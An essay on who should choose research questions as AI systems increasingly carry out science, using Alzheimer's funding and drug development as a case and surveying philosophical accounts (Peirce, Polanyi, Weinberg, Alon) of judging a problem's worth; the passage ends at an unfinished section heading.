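# Who chooses the research questions when AI does the science

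## What is a research agenda, and who sets it today?

A research agenda is the set of questions that a person, field, funder or society has decided to investigate, ranked by priority. Because money, laboratory space and trained people are scarce, choosing to study one question usually means leaving another for later or for good. Agenda-setting means deciding which questions to pursue and which findings matter. Execution is the work that follows, from running the experiments to writing up the results.

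People often speak of the agenda of science as if somebody had drawn it up. In practice the word covers at least five choices, which different people make in different places:

1. *How much goes to each field.* A country decides what to spend on medicine and what on physics, and within medicine what on dementia and what on cancer.
2. *Which area to work in.* A company, a charity or a young researcher decides to enter an area, or to leave it.
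3. *Which question to ask.* Within the area, someone decides what exactly they want to find out.
4. *Which hypothesis to test first.* Most questions have several possible answers, and nobody can afford to test them all at once.
5. *Which results to treat as important.* Once the results are in, someone decides which of them deserve attention, further work or use.

Politicians have the most say in how money is divided among fields, and specialists gain influence as the choices get narrower. In US federal funding, according to the National Academies' *Current Processes for Allocating Federal R&D Funds*, elected officials, senior civil servants and congressional staff divide the money among national goals and agencies, and technical experts inside the agencies then divide it among projects. *Structures enabling funding decisions* (2024), a paper from New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, justifies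 such arrangements on the grounds that a government has a legitimate interest in the outcomes its science money serves, but decisions need more expertise the closer they are to the research itself.

### Alzheimer's disease through the five levels

Alzheimer's disease, the commonest cause of dementia, shows who makes these choices, because so many of the decisions are on the public record.

In the United States, Congress largely decides how much money the field gets. For 2026 it gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, $47.2 billion, although the administration had recommended severe cuts, as Skinner noted for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI. Congress negotiated Alzheimer's funding separately. The House committee proposed an increase of $15 million over the previous year and the Senate committee proposed $100 million, according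 to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *House Appropriations Committee Advances 15 Million Increase for Alz Research* (2025). Congress adopted the larger increase, which brought federal spending on dementia research to about $3.9 billion a year, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *$100 Million Increase for Alzheimer's and Dementia Research Signed into Law* (2026).

The Alzheimer's Association, a charity, had pressed for that money, and it is now lobbying for a further $187 million in 2027, the increase that NIH's director has requested. Patients and their families can therefore influence how money is divided through an organised lobby, but those whose disease has no lobby have no obvious way to do so.

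Congress can fund a field but cannot make anyone work in it. Companies enter when they expect a treatment to be profitable. About 99% of drug candidates for Alzheimer's have failed to show a benefit, according to *Advances in the treatment of Alzheimer's disease*, and Pfizer left Alzheimer's research altogether after repeated setbacks. The companies that stay have a lot of influence over the agenda. *The Clinical Trials Landscape for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that industry funded 44.7% of the 1,681 Alzheimer's trials registered up to the end of 2023, and government funded 10.8%. *Current Clinical Trials of Alzheimer's Drugs* puts industry's share at 59% for the trials under way at the start of 2026. These figures leave out the laboratory work that trials build on, where public money plays a larger role. Charities fill some of the gaps. One Alzheimer's Association programme has put over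 $90 million into 83 projects, mainly early trials of riskier ideas.

A university scientist who has decided to study Alzheimer's still has to choose a research question. In the United States, the scientist usually proposes one, other scientists review the proposal, and NIH officials decide whether to fund it. NIH has recently shifted further towards questions that researchers propose themselves. It announced in *Introducing Highlighted Topics* (2025) that it would issue fewer highly specific funding calls. It now signals its interests through a list of suggested topics, which numbered more than 30 (NIH, 2026).

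Two other changes, by contrast, give officials more influence over which proposals are funded. WashU's *NIH Priorities in FY2026*, a guide for the university's own researchers, explains that under a funding strategy that took effect in January 2026, officials must weigh the reviewers' verdict alongside health priorities, available funds and the balance of the whole portfolio. Government Executive (2025) reported that an August 2025 executive order requires every federal agency to have a senior political appointee review grants, both when the agency announces a call and when it makes an award. Scientists therefore have more freedom to propose questions, but officials have more grounds for rejecting them. It is unclear from the rules alone which change matters more in practice.

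Scientists and companies choose most of the hypotheses that get tested. For years the leading idea in Alzheimer's research was that the disease begins when amyloid, a protein fragment, builds up in clumps in the brain, and drugs based on that idea dominated late-stage development, according to *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics*. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* counts 497 mid- and late-stage trials between 2010 and 2026. Of these, 153 aimed at amyloid, only 23 at tau, another protein that accumulates in the disease, and 22 at inflammation in the brain. Another 118 tested miscellaneous or unclassified approaches, so the field was less single-minded than its critics tend to suggest.

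It is hard to identify anyone who chose this concentration. Many sponsors' separate decisions produced it and have since reduced it. Over ten years, amyloid's share of the drugs in development fell from 33% to about 20%, while tau and inflammation each rose from 6% to about 20%, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026).

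Once a study has results, journal editors and their referees are the first to judge its importance, when they decide what to publish and where. Regulators, health services, doctors and patients judge afterwards, and they can reach opposite conclusions from the same trials. Lecanemab and donanemab are two drugs that clear amyloid from the brain. In trials, lecanemab slowed patients' decline by 27–33% over 18 months, and donanemab by 23–29% over 76 weeks, on a scale that combines cognition and everyday function. Britain's drug regulator licensed both in 2024, according to Alzheimer Europe's *NICE publishes final guidance recommending against routine NHS use*. But NICE, which decides which treatments the National Health Service should pay for, rejected both in June 2025. It said the drugs delay progression from mild to moderate disease by four to six months, and judged that benefit too small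 for the cost.

The manufacturers appealed, and the appeal panels upheld several of their complaints, according to Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026). One dispute was over the burden on carers, who were not patients in the trials. Eisai, which makes lecanemab, said the panel had found this burden "grossly under-estimated", as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE opens consultation on previously-rejected Alzheimer's treatments donanemab and lecanemab* reported. By July 2026 NICE's committees had met for a fourth time and the companies were in talks with NICE about access, according to Marshall's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026). In October Spain's health ministry confirmed its own refusal to fund the two drugs, as Redacción Médica's *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los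 fármacos para el alzhéimer* (2026) reported.

Much of this dispute is about what a few months are worth, to whom, and at what price, which more trial data would not settle. Companies have good reason to consider a health service's verdict on a drug when they choose what to develop next, so the way results are judged influences which areas are researched, even though the verdict is not itself a decision about research.

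So no single body sets the agenda for Alzheimer's research. In *Whose Priority?*, Hilgartner says of science in general that governments, companies, universities, laboratories and individuals all set priorities, often with different definitions of importance, and that most changes are small adjustments to what people were already doing. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), an essay on AI-driven science, treats this spread as one of science's strengths because it leaves room for discoveries nobody planned, such as penicillin.

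Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, accept that scientists and funders now choose most questions with little input from the people affected. The Alzheimer's case mostly fits this description. Patients' organisations have some influence when Congress divides the money, and they have research funds of their own, but the ordinary patient or carer has no comparable influence when a scientist picks a question or a company picks a hypothesis.

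### Setting an agenda and executing it

For most of the history of computing in science, machines played no part in these choices. Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* explains what has changed by splitting a researcher's job into planning and doing. Planning means forming goals, using values to choose among them, and working out how to reach them. Doing means running experiments, analysing data and building models.

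So far, most AI in science has been used to carry out research rather than to set its agenda. The best-known example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. People had already decided what the problem was, what kind of answer they wanted and why it mattered. They lacked a fast way to search through more possibilities than experiments could cover. Khosrowi calls this an execution-level task. AI tends to do well at such tasks when the problem has clear boundaries and there is plenty of good data.

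The newer systems that Khosrowi discusses recommend what to look for. One of them, SciMuse, generates research ideas from the scientific literature. Its makers asked more than a hundred research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate how interesting 4,400 of these ideas were, and the leaders gave nearly a quarter of them four or five out of five. AlphaFold is used to answer questions that people already have, while SciMuse suggests which questions to take up. Khosrowi worries that such suggestions may steer research in directions nobody has shown to be worthwhile.

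Setting a research agenda and carrying it out can be hard to separate. Khosrowi counts choosing hypotheses as part of setting the agenda. On this view, a scientist who asks Google's Co-Scientist for a ranked list of possible explanations for a puzzle still chooses the question but hands over part of the agenda, because the system helps choose the hypothesis. Even technical decisions can involve value judgements. Heidari and Mohseni give the example of deciding how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences.

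### AI research systems and the claim about people

An AI research system is software that carries out several steps of research, from proposing ideas to writing papers. It is built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and computer code. Typically several agents, each a language model with its own task and tools, share the work. One searches the literature, another writes and runs the analysis, and another looks for faults. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, September 2026) presented a system that takes a research problem and produces a finished paper without human help. It beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems taken from recent AI publications. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, November 2026) described OpenScientist, which investigates questions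 that a scientist defines. Among other things, OpenScientist measured how well blood markers for Alzheimer's perform and proposed how the protein tau might do damage inside cells. Laboratory science is harder to automate than computing because each test is slow and expensive. Laboratories have confirmed some findings produced by AI systems, but *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, August 2026) described the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

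In both of these demonstrations, people chose the questions. Work was divided similarly in the development of *Atria Dawn*, an AI system built with much help from AI agents. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports that people made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and in 85.5% of those about methods and parameters, even as the agents did more and more work between human instructions.

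Many scientists want to keep things this way, most often saying that people are better at choosing questions. King (2026), whose robot Adam was an early machine discoverer, writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that framing meaningful questions and recognising when a result matters "remains deeply human". In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, the microbiologist José Penadés, who had tried Co-Scientist, called asking a question "the most valuable thing" and said he did not know whether a machine could ask a very good one.

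This reason for keeping people in charge depends on a comparison that may change. Heidari and Mohseni defend a position that would hold even if it did. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that AI already does the central work of science better than people do, with fewer errors, less bias and less waste. They still hold that people who can be held to account should judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. In terms of the five levels, the claim to examine is that people should keep dividing the money, choosing the areas and the questions, and judging which results matter, even if AI takes over everything else.

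## Why should people go on choosing the questions if AI does the research better?

Two different arguments support having people choose the research questions. The competence argument is that people choose better than AI does. The authority argument is that the choice belongs to people, even if AI would choose better. Many scientists use both at once, and for now both support the same conclusion. If AI became the better judge, the two would conflict, because the competence argument would then favour letting AI choose.

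### The competence argument

King makes the competence argument when he says that people are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI might be bad at this by pointing to the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and ignoring everything else. AI systems learn from numerical scores and often need a lot of data, so researchers who rely on them tend to pick problems that offer both.

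Their main example is the search for a solid material to carry charge inside a battery. A program called MatterGen can design materials with whatever property its user specifies, but somebody who knows the field has to decide first whether it most needs a material that conducts better or one that factories can make in bulk. A model trained on published papers also lacks much of the knowledge an experienced chemist would use to decide, such as which candidates several laboratories have tried and abandoned without publishing the results.

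Engineers might fix these faults. Bisht and colleagues suggest training AI on scientific simulations and giving it a lasting record of its beliefs and objectives, which it could revise during an investigation. They want future AI scientists to select problems without relying on people.

In *AI and authorship*, Branas and Levine (2026) mix the two arguments. They would let scientists use AI to find gaps in the literature and generate hypotheses, but not to supply the original research question or draw the final conclusions. One of their reasons is that AI recycles what it was trained on, so its questions would become more and more derivative. This argument about competence is getting weaker. In October 2026, OpenAI released many new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which shows that a model trained on past work can go beyond it, at least when people supply the problems.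 Their other reason, which would hold even if AI asked excellent questions, is that a scientific paper is a record of human judgement about what mattered, and somebody has to be responsible for it.

### The authority argument

Heidari and Mohseni begin with an imaginary oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why its answers are right. They write that people should use the answers, but somebody would still have to decide what to ask and what the answers mean for us. They assume that AI outperforms researchers at the core tasks of science, but make no assumption about whether it will act on human values.

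In their view, one indispensable aim of science is lasting human understanding of the world, shared across a community and used for human ends. They give three reasons to value it. Understanding is worth having for its own sake. It is also useful, because people who understand something can notice and correct mistakes, including those made by the AI systems they depend on. Finally, a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they need to understand something to contest it.

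From this they derive a test with two parts, which a team should apply before it hands a task to AI:

1. *Human understanding.* The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims on its own, and must keep the skills to do so.
2. *Human direction.* Accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

They divide the second job between two groups. The communities that research affects, and the institutions that represent people more widely, should have authority over its goals, priorities and uses, while researchers should have it over hypotheses, methods and interpretation. In Alzheimer's research, patients, carers and funders might decide how much effort to put into easing the burden on carers, and scientists would decide how to study it. The two groups sometimes have to decide together, because technical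 choices can involve values. AI may make proposals to both.

Self-government is the strongest of the three reasons for people to go on choosing the questions. Valuing understanding for its own sake gives less support, because people could still study the answers if AI chose the questions. The need to catch mistakes gives some support, since people who choose for themselves provide a check on the AI. But Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would be weaker if somebody could verify that an AI shared our aims.

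They also answer the objection that science already depends on trust. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, but someone usually can, and others can question that person. AI, however, may take over a task and leave nobody who understands it. This matters for choosing questions because people who cannot follow a field cannot judge a proposal about where it should go next.

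Heidari and Mohseni do not rule out that AI systems could become members of the scientific community and share in its decisions. An AI system now has no reputation to lose, and nobody can sanction it as they would a colleague. If that changed, they write, the wider community would have to decide how to share control over the direction of research with it. So even the authority argument might not hold forever.

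The psychologists and neuroscientists Botvinick and Gershman reach a similar conclusion in Binz, Alaniz and colleagues' *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025), a debate among four groups of scientists. They base their case on how values change. Scientists no longer approach homosexuality as a disorder or study genetics from a eugenic viewpoint. An AI might serve the values of its day faithfully, but they think letting it govern how those values develop would be a very different matter. The examples also count against people choosing the questions, since people directed the eugenic research. But people later rejected that research, and an AI perfectly aligned with the eugenicists of the 1920s would presumably have kept proposing more of it.

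Schulz and five colleagues disagree with them in the same debate, asking why scientists should refuse AI's help if it had proved good at choosing fruitful topics and kept to ethical and legal rules. The answer depends on who decides what "fruitful" means. If people decide that it means effective drugs, AI is only choosing how to reach a human goal, which is compatible with much of the authority argument. But people hand over the goal as well if they let AI decide what counts as fruitful.

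### Meaningful work and practice

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, objects to automated science for a more personal reason. At NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, he protested that replacing people throughout research would take away work they love and an important source of meaning in their lives. When asked, he said his objection would hold even if AI could cure cancer sooner. In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), he welcomes AI tools that make people better at science but calls it "terrible" to automate people out of it.

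Scientists' loss of meaningful work would be real, but it is a weak reason for keeping the choice of questions in particular. Scientists also find meaning in experiments, analysis and argument, and if AI did all of that, choosing the questions would occupy far fewer of them. Keeping the choice for this reason would also put scientists' fulfilment ahead of patients' health. Most people do not do research for a living, and a warehouse worker with cancer would lose no meaningful work if AI took over cancer research, and might gain years of life.

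A better argument is that people learn to choose questions by doing research. Chirag Shah, an information scientist, writes in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science* (2026) that judgement comes from practice, including failed experiments and arguments over ambiguous data. *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* compares automating such work to taking a forklift to the gym. If this is right, people can't just choose the questions and leave the rest of the research to AI, because after a generation they might no longer choose well. Heidari and Mohseni propose that young researchers practise the main skills, including choosing questions, without AI until they are competent.

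### The case for letting AI choose

Slower science can lead to more deaths. The systems biologist Kitano (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, expected AI to make discoveries that would save millions of people. If a treatment would prevent 100,000 deaths a year, then 100,000 people die for each year it is delayed, and wanting to choose the research question ourselves is a weak reason to give their families.

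Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment that works in trials before anyone understands it, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. In exceptional emergencies, researchers could even skip trying to understand their results during the research, if a democratic process approved this, the researchers disclosed it, and the results later got priority for study. Heidari and Mohseni admit that some downside remains.

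But these replies mostly concern what is lost for the sake of understanding. Under them, people would go on choosing the questions even in an emergency, and that does harm too if AI would choose better. If an AI had correctly advised the sponsors of Alzheimer's trials in 2010 to put less into amyloid and try other targets, and the sponsors had refused, patients would have been worse off.

Heidari and Mohseni want people to consider better proposals from AI. They think people should set the standards for judging these proposals, adopt them for reasons they can state, and have real power to reject them openly. This reduces what research loses when people make the choice. But if people nearly always accept AI's proposals, their authority changes little, and if they often reject proposals from a better judge, research suffers.

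People may reject an AI's proposal because they want something else or because they misjudge the facts, such as a drug's chances of working. The authority argument is strongest in the first case, when people and AI disagree about goals. When they disagree about facts, and AI is known to be more accurate, it is hard to see what the human veto protects.

People have also chosen research questions poorly. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, says in Undark that past injustice has affected who gets to do science and whose questions go unanswered. An AI that weighed everyone's preferences might serve the public better than a panel of specialists. Heidari and Mohseni accept this and would welcome such an AI as an adviser, but they conclude that societies should bring more people into the deliberation rather than replace it. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but a funder deciding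 next year's grants has to choose between the AI and the panel that exists now.

### Would a perfect prediction replace an election?

Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should still choose research priorities even if an AI knew our values perfectly and could tell us which priorities we would choose. They compare this to an election. If an AI could forecast elections without ever being wrong, citizens would still need to vote, because the winner's authority comes from their deliberation and votes. Heidari and Mohseni think research priorities get their authority in the same way. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, they hold that people settle what is significant by deliberating about it, so an AI's prediction could not replace that deliberation.

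The analogy works well for national priorities. When a legislature divides a research budget, it spends the taxes of people who would have divided it differently. They have some reason to accept the result because they had a say and can try again next year. Basing the budget on a forecast, even an accurate one, would not in itself give them a say or a chance to change the result.

It works badly for the choice of a hypothesis. People don't vote on whether to test a drug against tau or one against inflammation, because which is more likely to help is a question of fact. Heidari and Mohseni class judgements about hypotheses as epistemic, meaning they concern what is true. Yet they also describe choosing among thousands of drug candidates as "a judgment about what we care about". In part it is, since drugs differ in side effects, price and the patients they would help. But once people have decided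 how much each of those matters, the rest is forecasting, and the argument assumes that AI forecasts better.

Heidari and Mohseni do allow people to delegate many routine choices, as long as they keep the standards and the power to refuse. There may also be good reasons unrelated to elections for leaving hypotheses to scientists: it would maintain their skills, and it might stop a field from relying on a single idea. Of the five levels of agenda-setting, the analogy best fits dividing public money and deciding what results mean for society. It partly fits the choice of areas and questions, and hardly fits the choice of hypotheses. It also fits companies and charities poorly, since they spend their own money and are not elected.

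An election also settles who is entitled to decide, which is a separate question from who would decide well. Voters can fairly choose a bad government. Similarly, a country could hold a fair and open debate about research, neglect a disease it could have cured, and still have been entitled to make that choice. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that human judgement can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. They do not say how much worse human choices could get before the harm outweighed people's right to make them.

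Democracy also doesn't require people to make every decision themselves. Legislatures let central banks set interest rates and regulators approve drugs. A parliament could likewise vote to let an AI distribute grants to pursue goals the parliament had set. The election analogy gives no obvious reason to forbid this, provided parliament could inspect the results and take the power back. Heidari and Mohseni could object that an AI, unlike a central banker, doesn't have to answer for its decisions. A minister who answered for the AI's grants might meet that objection, if the minister understood the grants well enough to defend them.

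### Machines that choose their own problems

Some researchers want AI to choose the questions. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, calls for AI that can make major discoveries autonomously and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. One of the challenge's two goals is an AI scientist "capable of making strategic choices on the topic of research".

Kitano thinks human priorities hold science back. Scientists look for discoveries they expect to be significant, but a great discovery may depend on several earlier ones that looked unimportant, and people who follow only promising paths will never reach it. Kitano therefore wants AI to generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, without ranking them by importance, and expects some to lead to major discoveries. Kitano compares this to the board game Go, where AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, became a stronger player than AlphaGo,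 which learned partly from them.

Kitano acknowledges that science differs from Go because the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite and testing one can be slow and expensive. Even an AI would have to test some before others, so it would need priorities. Kitano also expects the AI's owners to influence those priorities. Investors will want a return, and even a system left to explore freely would reflect its owner's intentions to some degree. Letting AI choose the questions may therefore mean letting its owner choose them, which is a reason for public control even if the AI's judgement is excellent.

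Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want to turn curiosity, interest and surprise into quantities that a machine can maximise. One existing measure, Bayesian surprise, calculates how much a result changes someone's beliefs. A result that raises confidence in a hypothesis from 50% to 90% scores about 0.53 bits, whether the hypothesis concerns a fatal disease or the weight of the pebbles on one beach.

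Krenn and Champion agree that such measures miss much of what scientists mean by surprise. Krenn helped build SciMuse, but even with scientists' ratings of its ideas, the two write that they cannot yet explain what makes an idea interesting. In a world of fully independent artificial scientists, they expect people to set the "grand directions" and allocate the resources, because those decisions involve ethics and the needs of society. They would let machines develop interests of their own within those limits. The election analogy supports roughly the same division of labour, although Heidari and Mohseni want people to keep a larger share.

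### What the authority argument needs

One of the authority argument's three premises is that a research question's significance depends on people's goals. If some questions matter regardless of what anyone wants, AI might be better than people at finding them, and people who chose differently would be mistaken.

Human deliberation also has to be good enough, though it need not match AI's. If people choose so badly that many others suffer, their right to choose becomes hard to defend, especially to those who suffer and had no say.

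People really choose the questions only if they understand what AI proposes, have time to consider it, and can pursue something else. When a committee approves whatever AI ranks first, the AI or its owner sets the agenda, even if the committee has formal authority.

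## How do scientists judge whether a problem is worth solving?

Anyone choosing a research question has to guess, before starting, how likely they are to get an answer, how much time and money it would take, and how valuable the answer would be. Scientists and philosophers have written advice about this for well over a century. They mostly agree on how to treat the first two, but disagree about what makes an answer valuable and who should judge.

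### Worth testing, even if it is probably wrong

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice of hypotheses as a problem in economics. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), he pointed out that disproving a single hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives, while the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite. He advised testing the simplest first. He thought people had some instinct for guessing right, at least about mechanics and about how other people think, and that this instinct favoured simple ideas. A simple hypothesis also has predictions that are easier to work out, so scientists can reject it with little effort if it is wrong.

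An improbable idea may deserve the first test if it is much quicker to check. If one hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true and takes an afternoon to check, and another has a 50% chance and takes ten years, a sensible team starts with the first. Testing a hypothesis first doesn't commit anyone to believing it. Peirce went further in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), arguing that there are so many ideas, and checking each one takes so much time, energy and money, that economy should override every other consideration.

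Philosophers now use the word pursuitworthiness for whether an idea deserves work now, as distinct from whether it is likely to be true. The philosopher Larry Laudan made the distinction prominent in the 1970s by separating the context of pursuit, in which scientists decide what to work on, from the context of acceptance, in which they decide what to believe. His rule, as von Eckardt (1990) summarises it in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, is that scientists can rationally pursue a research tradition (a family of theories with shared methods and assumptions) if its theories are improving faster at solving problems than its rivals' theories are. Suppose an old tradition has solved a hundred problems, but only one in the past decade, and a new one has solved ten, all of them recently. A scientist could go on accepting the old tradition and still have good reason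 to work on the new one.

Laudan's rule is less exact than it looks because it depends on counting and weighing solved problems. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1978), a commentary on his book, noted this requirement. Ten trivial solutions may be worth less than one important one, so anyone applying the rule must already know which problems matter. The rule also can't help judge an idea too new to have a record of solved problems.

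Nyrup's *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* draws on Peirce and uses decision theory to judge hypotheses by the expected consequences of pursuing them. This approach avoids relying on past success, but someone still has to assign values to those consequences. Khosrowi concedes that people can rarely measure and agree on pursuitworthiness.

### Who judges what an answer is worth?

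Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, left the judgement to scientists as a profession. In *The Republic of Science* (1962) he described a scientist looking for a problem neither too hard nor too easy, since either would waste the scientist's abilities. The scientist then judges how important the solution would be by the profession's standards, which Polanyi grouped under three headings:

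- *Plausibility.* The work has to be believable in the light of current knowledge.
- *Scientific value.* This combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of theory, and the interest of the subject itself. Polanyi thought physics made up for its dull subject matter with accuracy and theoretical scope, while biology was less exact but studied more interesting things.
- *Originality.* This is the degree of surprise a discovery should cause among scientists. The discovery of Neptune was daring and ingenious, though it had no great importance for theory.

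The first two standards favour conformity, while the third rewards dissent. Polanyi thought science needed this tension, but he was willing to put plausibility first. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving far more energy to a metal wire than anyone thought possible. If true, Polanyi wrote, this would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi judged that they had missed nothing by ignoring it. Peirce's reasoning suggests that, before anyone knew the outcome, a repeat could have been worthwhile even at very long odds, because the experiment was simple and so much was at stake.

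Polanyi rejected attempts to steer research towards public welfare. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, thought scientists who wanted large sums of public money had to show what the public would get for it. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, Weinberg (1963) distinguished internal criteria from external ones. Internal criteria concern how well scientists can do the work, including whether the field is ripe for progress and its people are competent. External criteria concern why the work should be done at all. They are technological merit, social merit and scientific merit, which Weinberg defined as how much a field helps the fields around it.

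Experts in a field can apply the internal criteria, but Weinberg did not trust them with the external ones. On a panel of specialists, he wrote, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". He wanted scientists from neighbouring fields on every panel. Polanyi also relied on scientists in neighbouring fields, because he thought overlapping specialities kept standards roughly equal from astronomy to medicine. But he saw no need for a separate test of social merit.

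Weinberg then graded five fields. Molecular biology got an A+ for scientific merit, because so much of the rest of biology depended on it, and high marks for nearly everything else. High-energy physics, the study of particles smaller than the atomic nucleus, had excellent people and plenty to do, but Weinberg thought it contributed little to other sciences and essentially nothing directly to human welfare. The behavioural sciences mattered to every part of human life, but their researchers didn't seem to know how to attack the big problems. He marked down crewed space flight as remote from human affairs, and asked whether a man on the moon would bring more prestige than stopping farmland in Pakistan from becoming waterlogged. Nuclear energy, his own field, did very well, though he admitted he was not impartial.

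Victor Weisskopf, who ran CERN, the European laboratory for high-energy physics, accepted all three external criteria and even Weinberg's definition of scientific merit, but still reached the opposite conclusion. In his and Weinberg's *Two Open Letters* (June 1964), Weisskopf argued that protons and neutrons are the basis of all matter, so research into their structure could hardly be remote from the rest of science. He added that most scientists had no use for the theory of relativity either, but that its insight into space and time would have justified a great deal of spending.

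Weinberg replied that relativity had been cheap. He preferred to compare high-energy physics with quantum mechanics. In 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science, but in 1964 hardly any field needed results from high-energy physics to make progress. Weisskopf used "relevant to other sciences" to mean that a discovery would change how scientists understand the world, while Weinberg meant that it would help them get on with their work. The two men shared criteria but ranked the fields differently, and each rated his own laboratory's field highly.

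In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), the biologist Uri Alon advises individual scientists to plot problems on two axes, feasibility (how long the project should take) and interest (how much it should add to knowledge). The scientist then crosses out every problem that another one beats on both axes. The remaining problems form what economists call a Pareto front, along which more interesting problems are always less feasible.

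The right point on that front depends on the person. A new PhD student needs an easy problem, because early success builds confidence. Someone starting a laboratory may want a grand challenge that will last ten years and can be divided into smaller projects.

Alon regards interest as personal, and suggests that scientists ask which problem they would work on if they were the only person on earth. He argues, from experience rather than data, that people who follow their own interests work harder and do better science. This is reasonable advice for someone who already has a salary and a laboratory, but Weinberg would not have accepted it as a reason for funding. Weinberg wrote that scientists can't expect society to pay for science on the grounds that they find it "an enchanting diversion".

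### Chance, value and cost in one sum

Alon's plot narrows the choice but can't settle it, because it has no exchange rate between the two axes. A simple formula supplies one:

*score = chance of success × value of the answer − cost*

Suppose a team can pursue only one of two questions, and has put value and cost on the same scale. Question A is unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if it did, while Question B is safer but worth less. The table scores both under current conditions, then again assuming AI makes research much cheaper and more likely to succeed.

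| | Chance | Value | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without AI | 10% | 500 | 20 | 30 |
| B, without AI | 60% | 80 | 20 | 28 |
| A, with AI | 80% | 500 | 1 | 399 |
| B, with AI | 90% | 80 | 1 | 71 |

Without AI, the questions are nearly tied. If A's chance of success were 9% instead of 10%, A would score 25 and B would win, so the team has good reason to argue about feasibility. With AI, both questions will probably succeed at almost no cost, and the ranking depends mainly on whether A's answer is worth so much more than B's. B would be the better choice only if the team were overvaluing A more than fivefold. However, wrongly picking B would now lose 328 points, compared with 2 without AI.

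People may still disagree about value, as they did over the Alzheimer's drugs. If one funder values A's answer at 500 and another at 50, the second gives A a score of 39 and chooses B. AI has made both projects easier but has not reduced the funders' disagreement.

An obvious reply is that the team should do both, since each question now takes only 1 unit. With the 20 units it once needed for a single question, it could pursue twenty. Weinberg made a similar exception for cheap research. He thought only expensive science had to compete, and was happy for society to support small-scale science with no external merit, as it supports artists, provided that the field was ripe and the scientists were good. Alon's rule that new members of his laboratory wait three months before committing to a problem makes sense because projects take years. If AI could finish one in a week, it might be quicker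 to try several.

Cheap research could make some choices unnecessary, but not where other resources remained scarce. A drug trial still needs patients and months of observation, and people still have to read the results and decide what to do about them. Weinberg pointed out in 1963 that even unlimited money would leave a shortage of competent people.

### What the formula leaves out

These judgments leave out surprises. A team can estimate the value of the answer it expects, but not of a discovery nobody has imagined. Weinberg conceded that when physicists discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, nobody could have guessed that chemists would use it to work out the structure of molecules. But he thought such technological windfalls were the exception, and that waiting for them was an overrated way to solve a practical problem.

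Alon thinks surprises are common within projects. He describes a scientist who sets out from A towards an answer, B, and soon enters "the cloud", a period when experiments fail and the original assumptions stop making sense. There the scientist may notice a different problem, C, that is more interesting or more feasible than B. The formula gives C no value at the start because nobody knows it exists. A team can correct for this a little by favouring unfamiliar areas or by rescoring its options as the work goes on.

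The formula also treats each question as if it stood alone. In *Economy of Research*, Peirce observed that knowledge is worth more if it saves trouble in finding other knowledge, and that some pieces of information are useful only in combination. Consider a blood test that detects a disease early and a drug that works only on early cases. Suppose each costs 20 to develop and has a 50% chance of success, and that either one alone is worth 10 but the two together are worth 200. A funder who scored them separately would give each 5 − 20, or −15, and reject both. But the pair has a 25% chance of yielding 200 and a 50% chance of yielding 10, for an expected value of 55. Subtracting the combined cost of 40 leaves a score of 15, so the two are worth funding together.

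The opposite happens when one answer can replace another. If two methods would measure the same thing equally well, success with the first makes the second worth much less.

Peirce added that research has diminishing returns. The first rough answer to a question is often useful and takes little effort, while each further gain in precision takes more effort and adds less. He therefore advised starting with the most rewarding study and, once continuing it would be no more rewarding than starting the next, working on both. This rule divides effort among studies, whereas the formula in its simple form is used to choose only one.

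### How mathematicians grade unsolved problems

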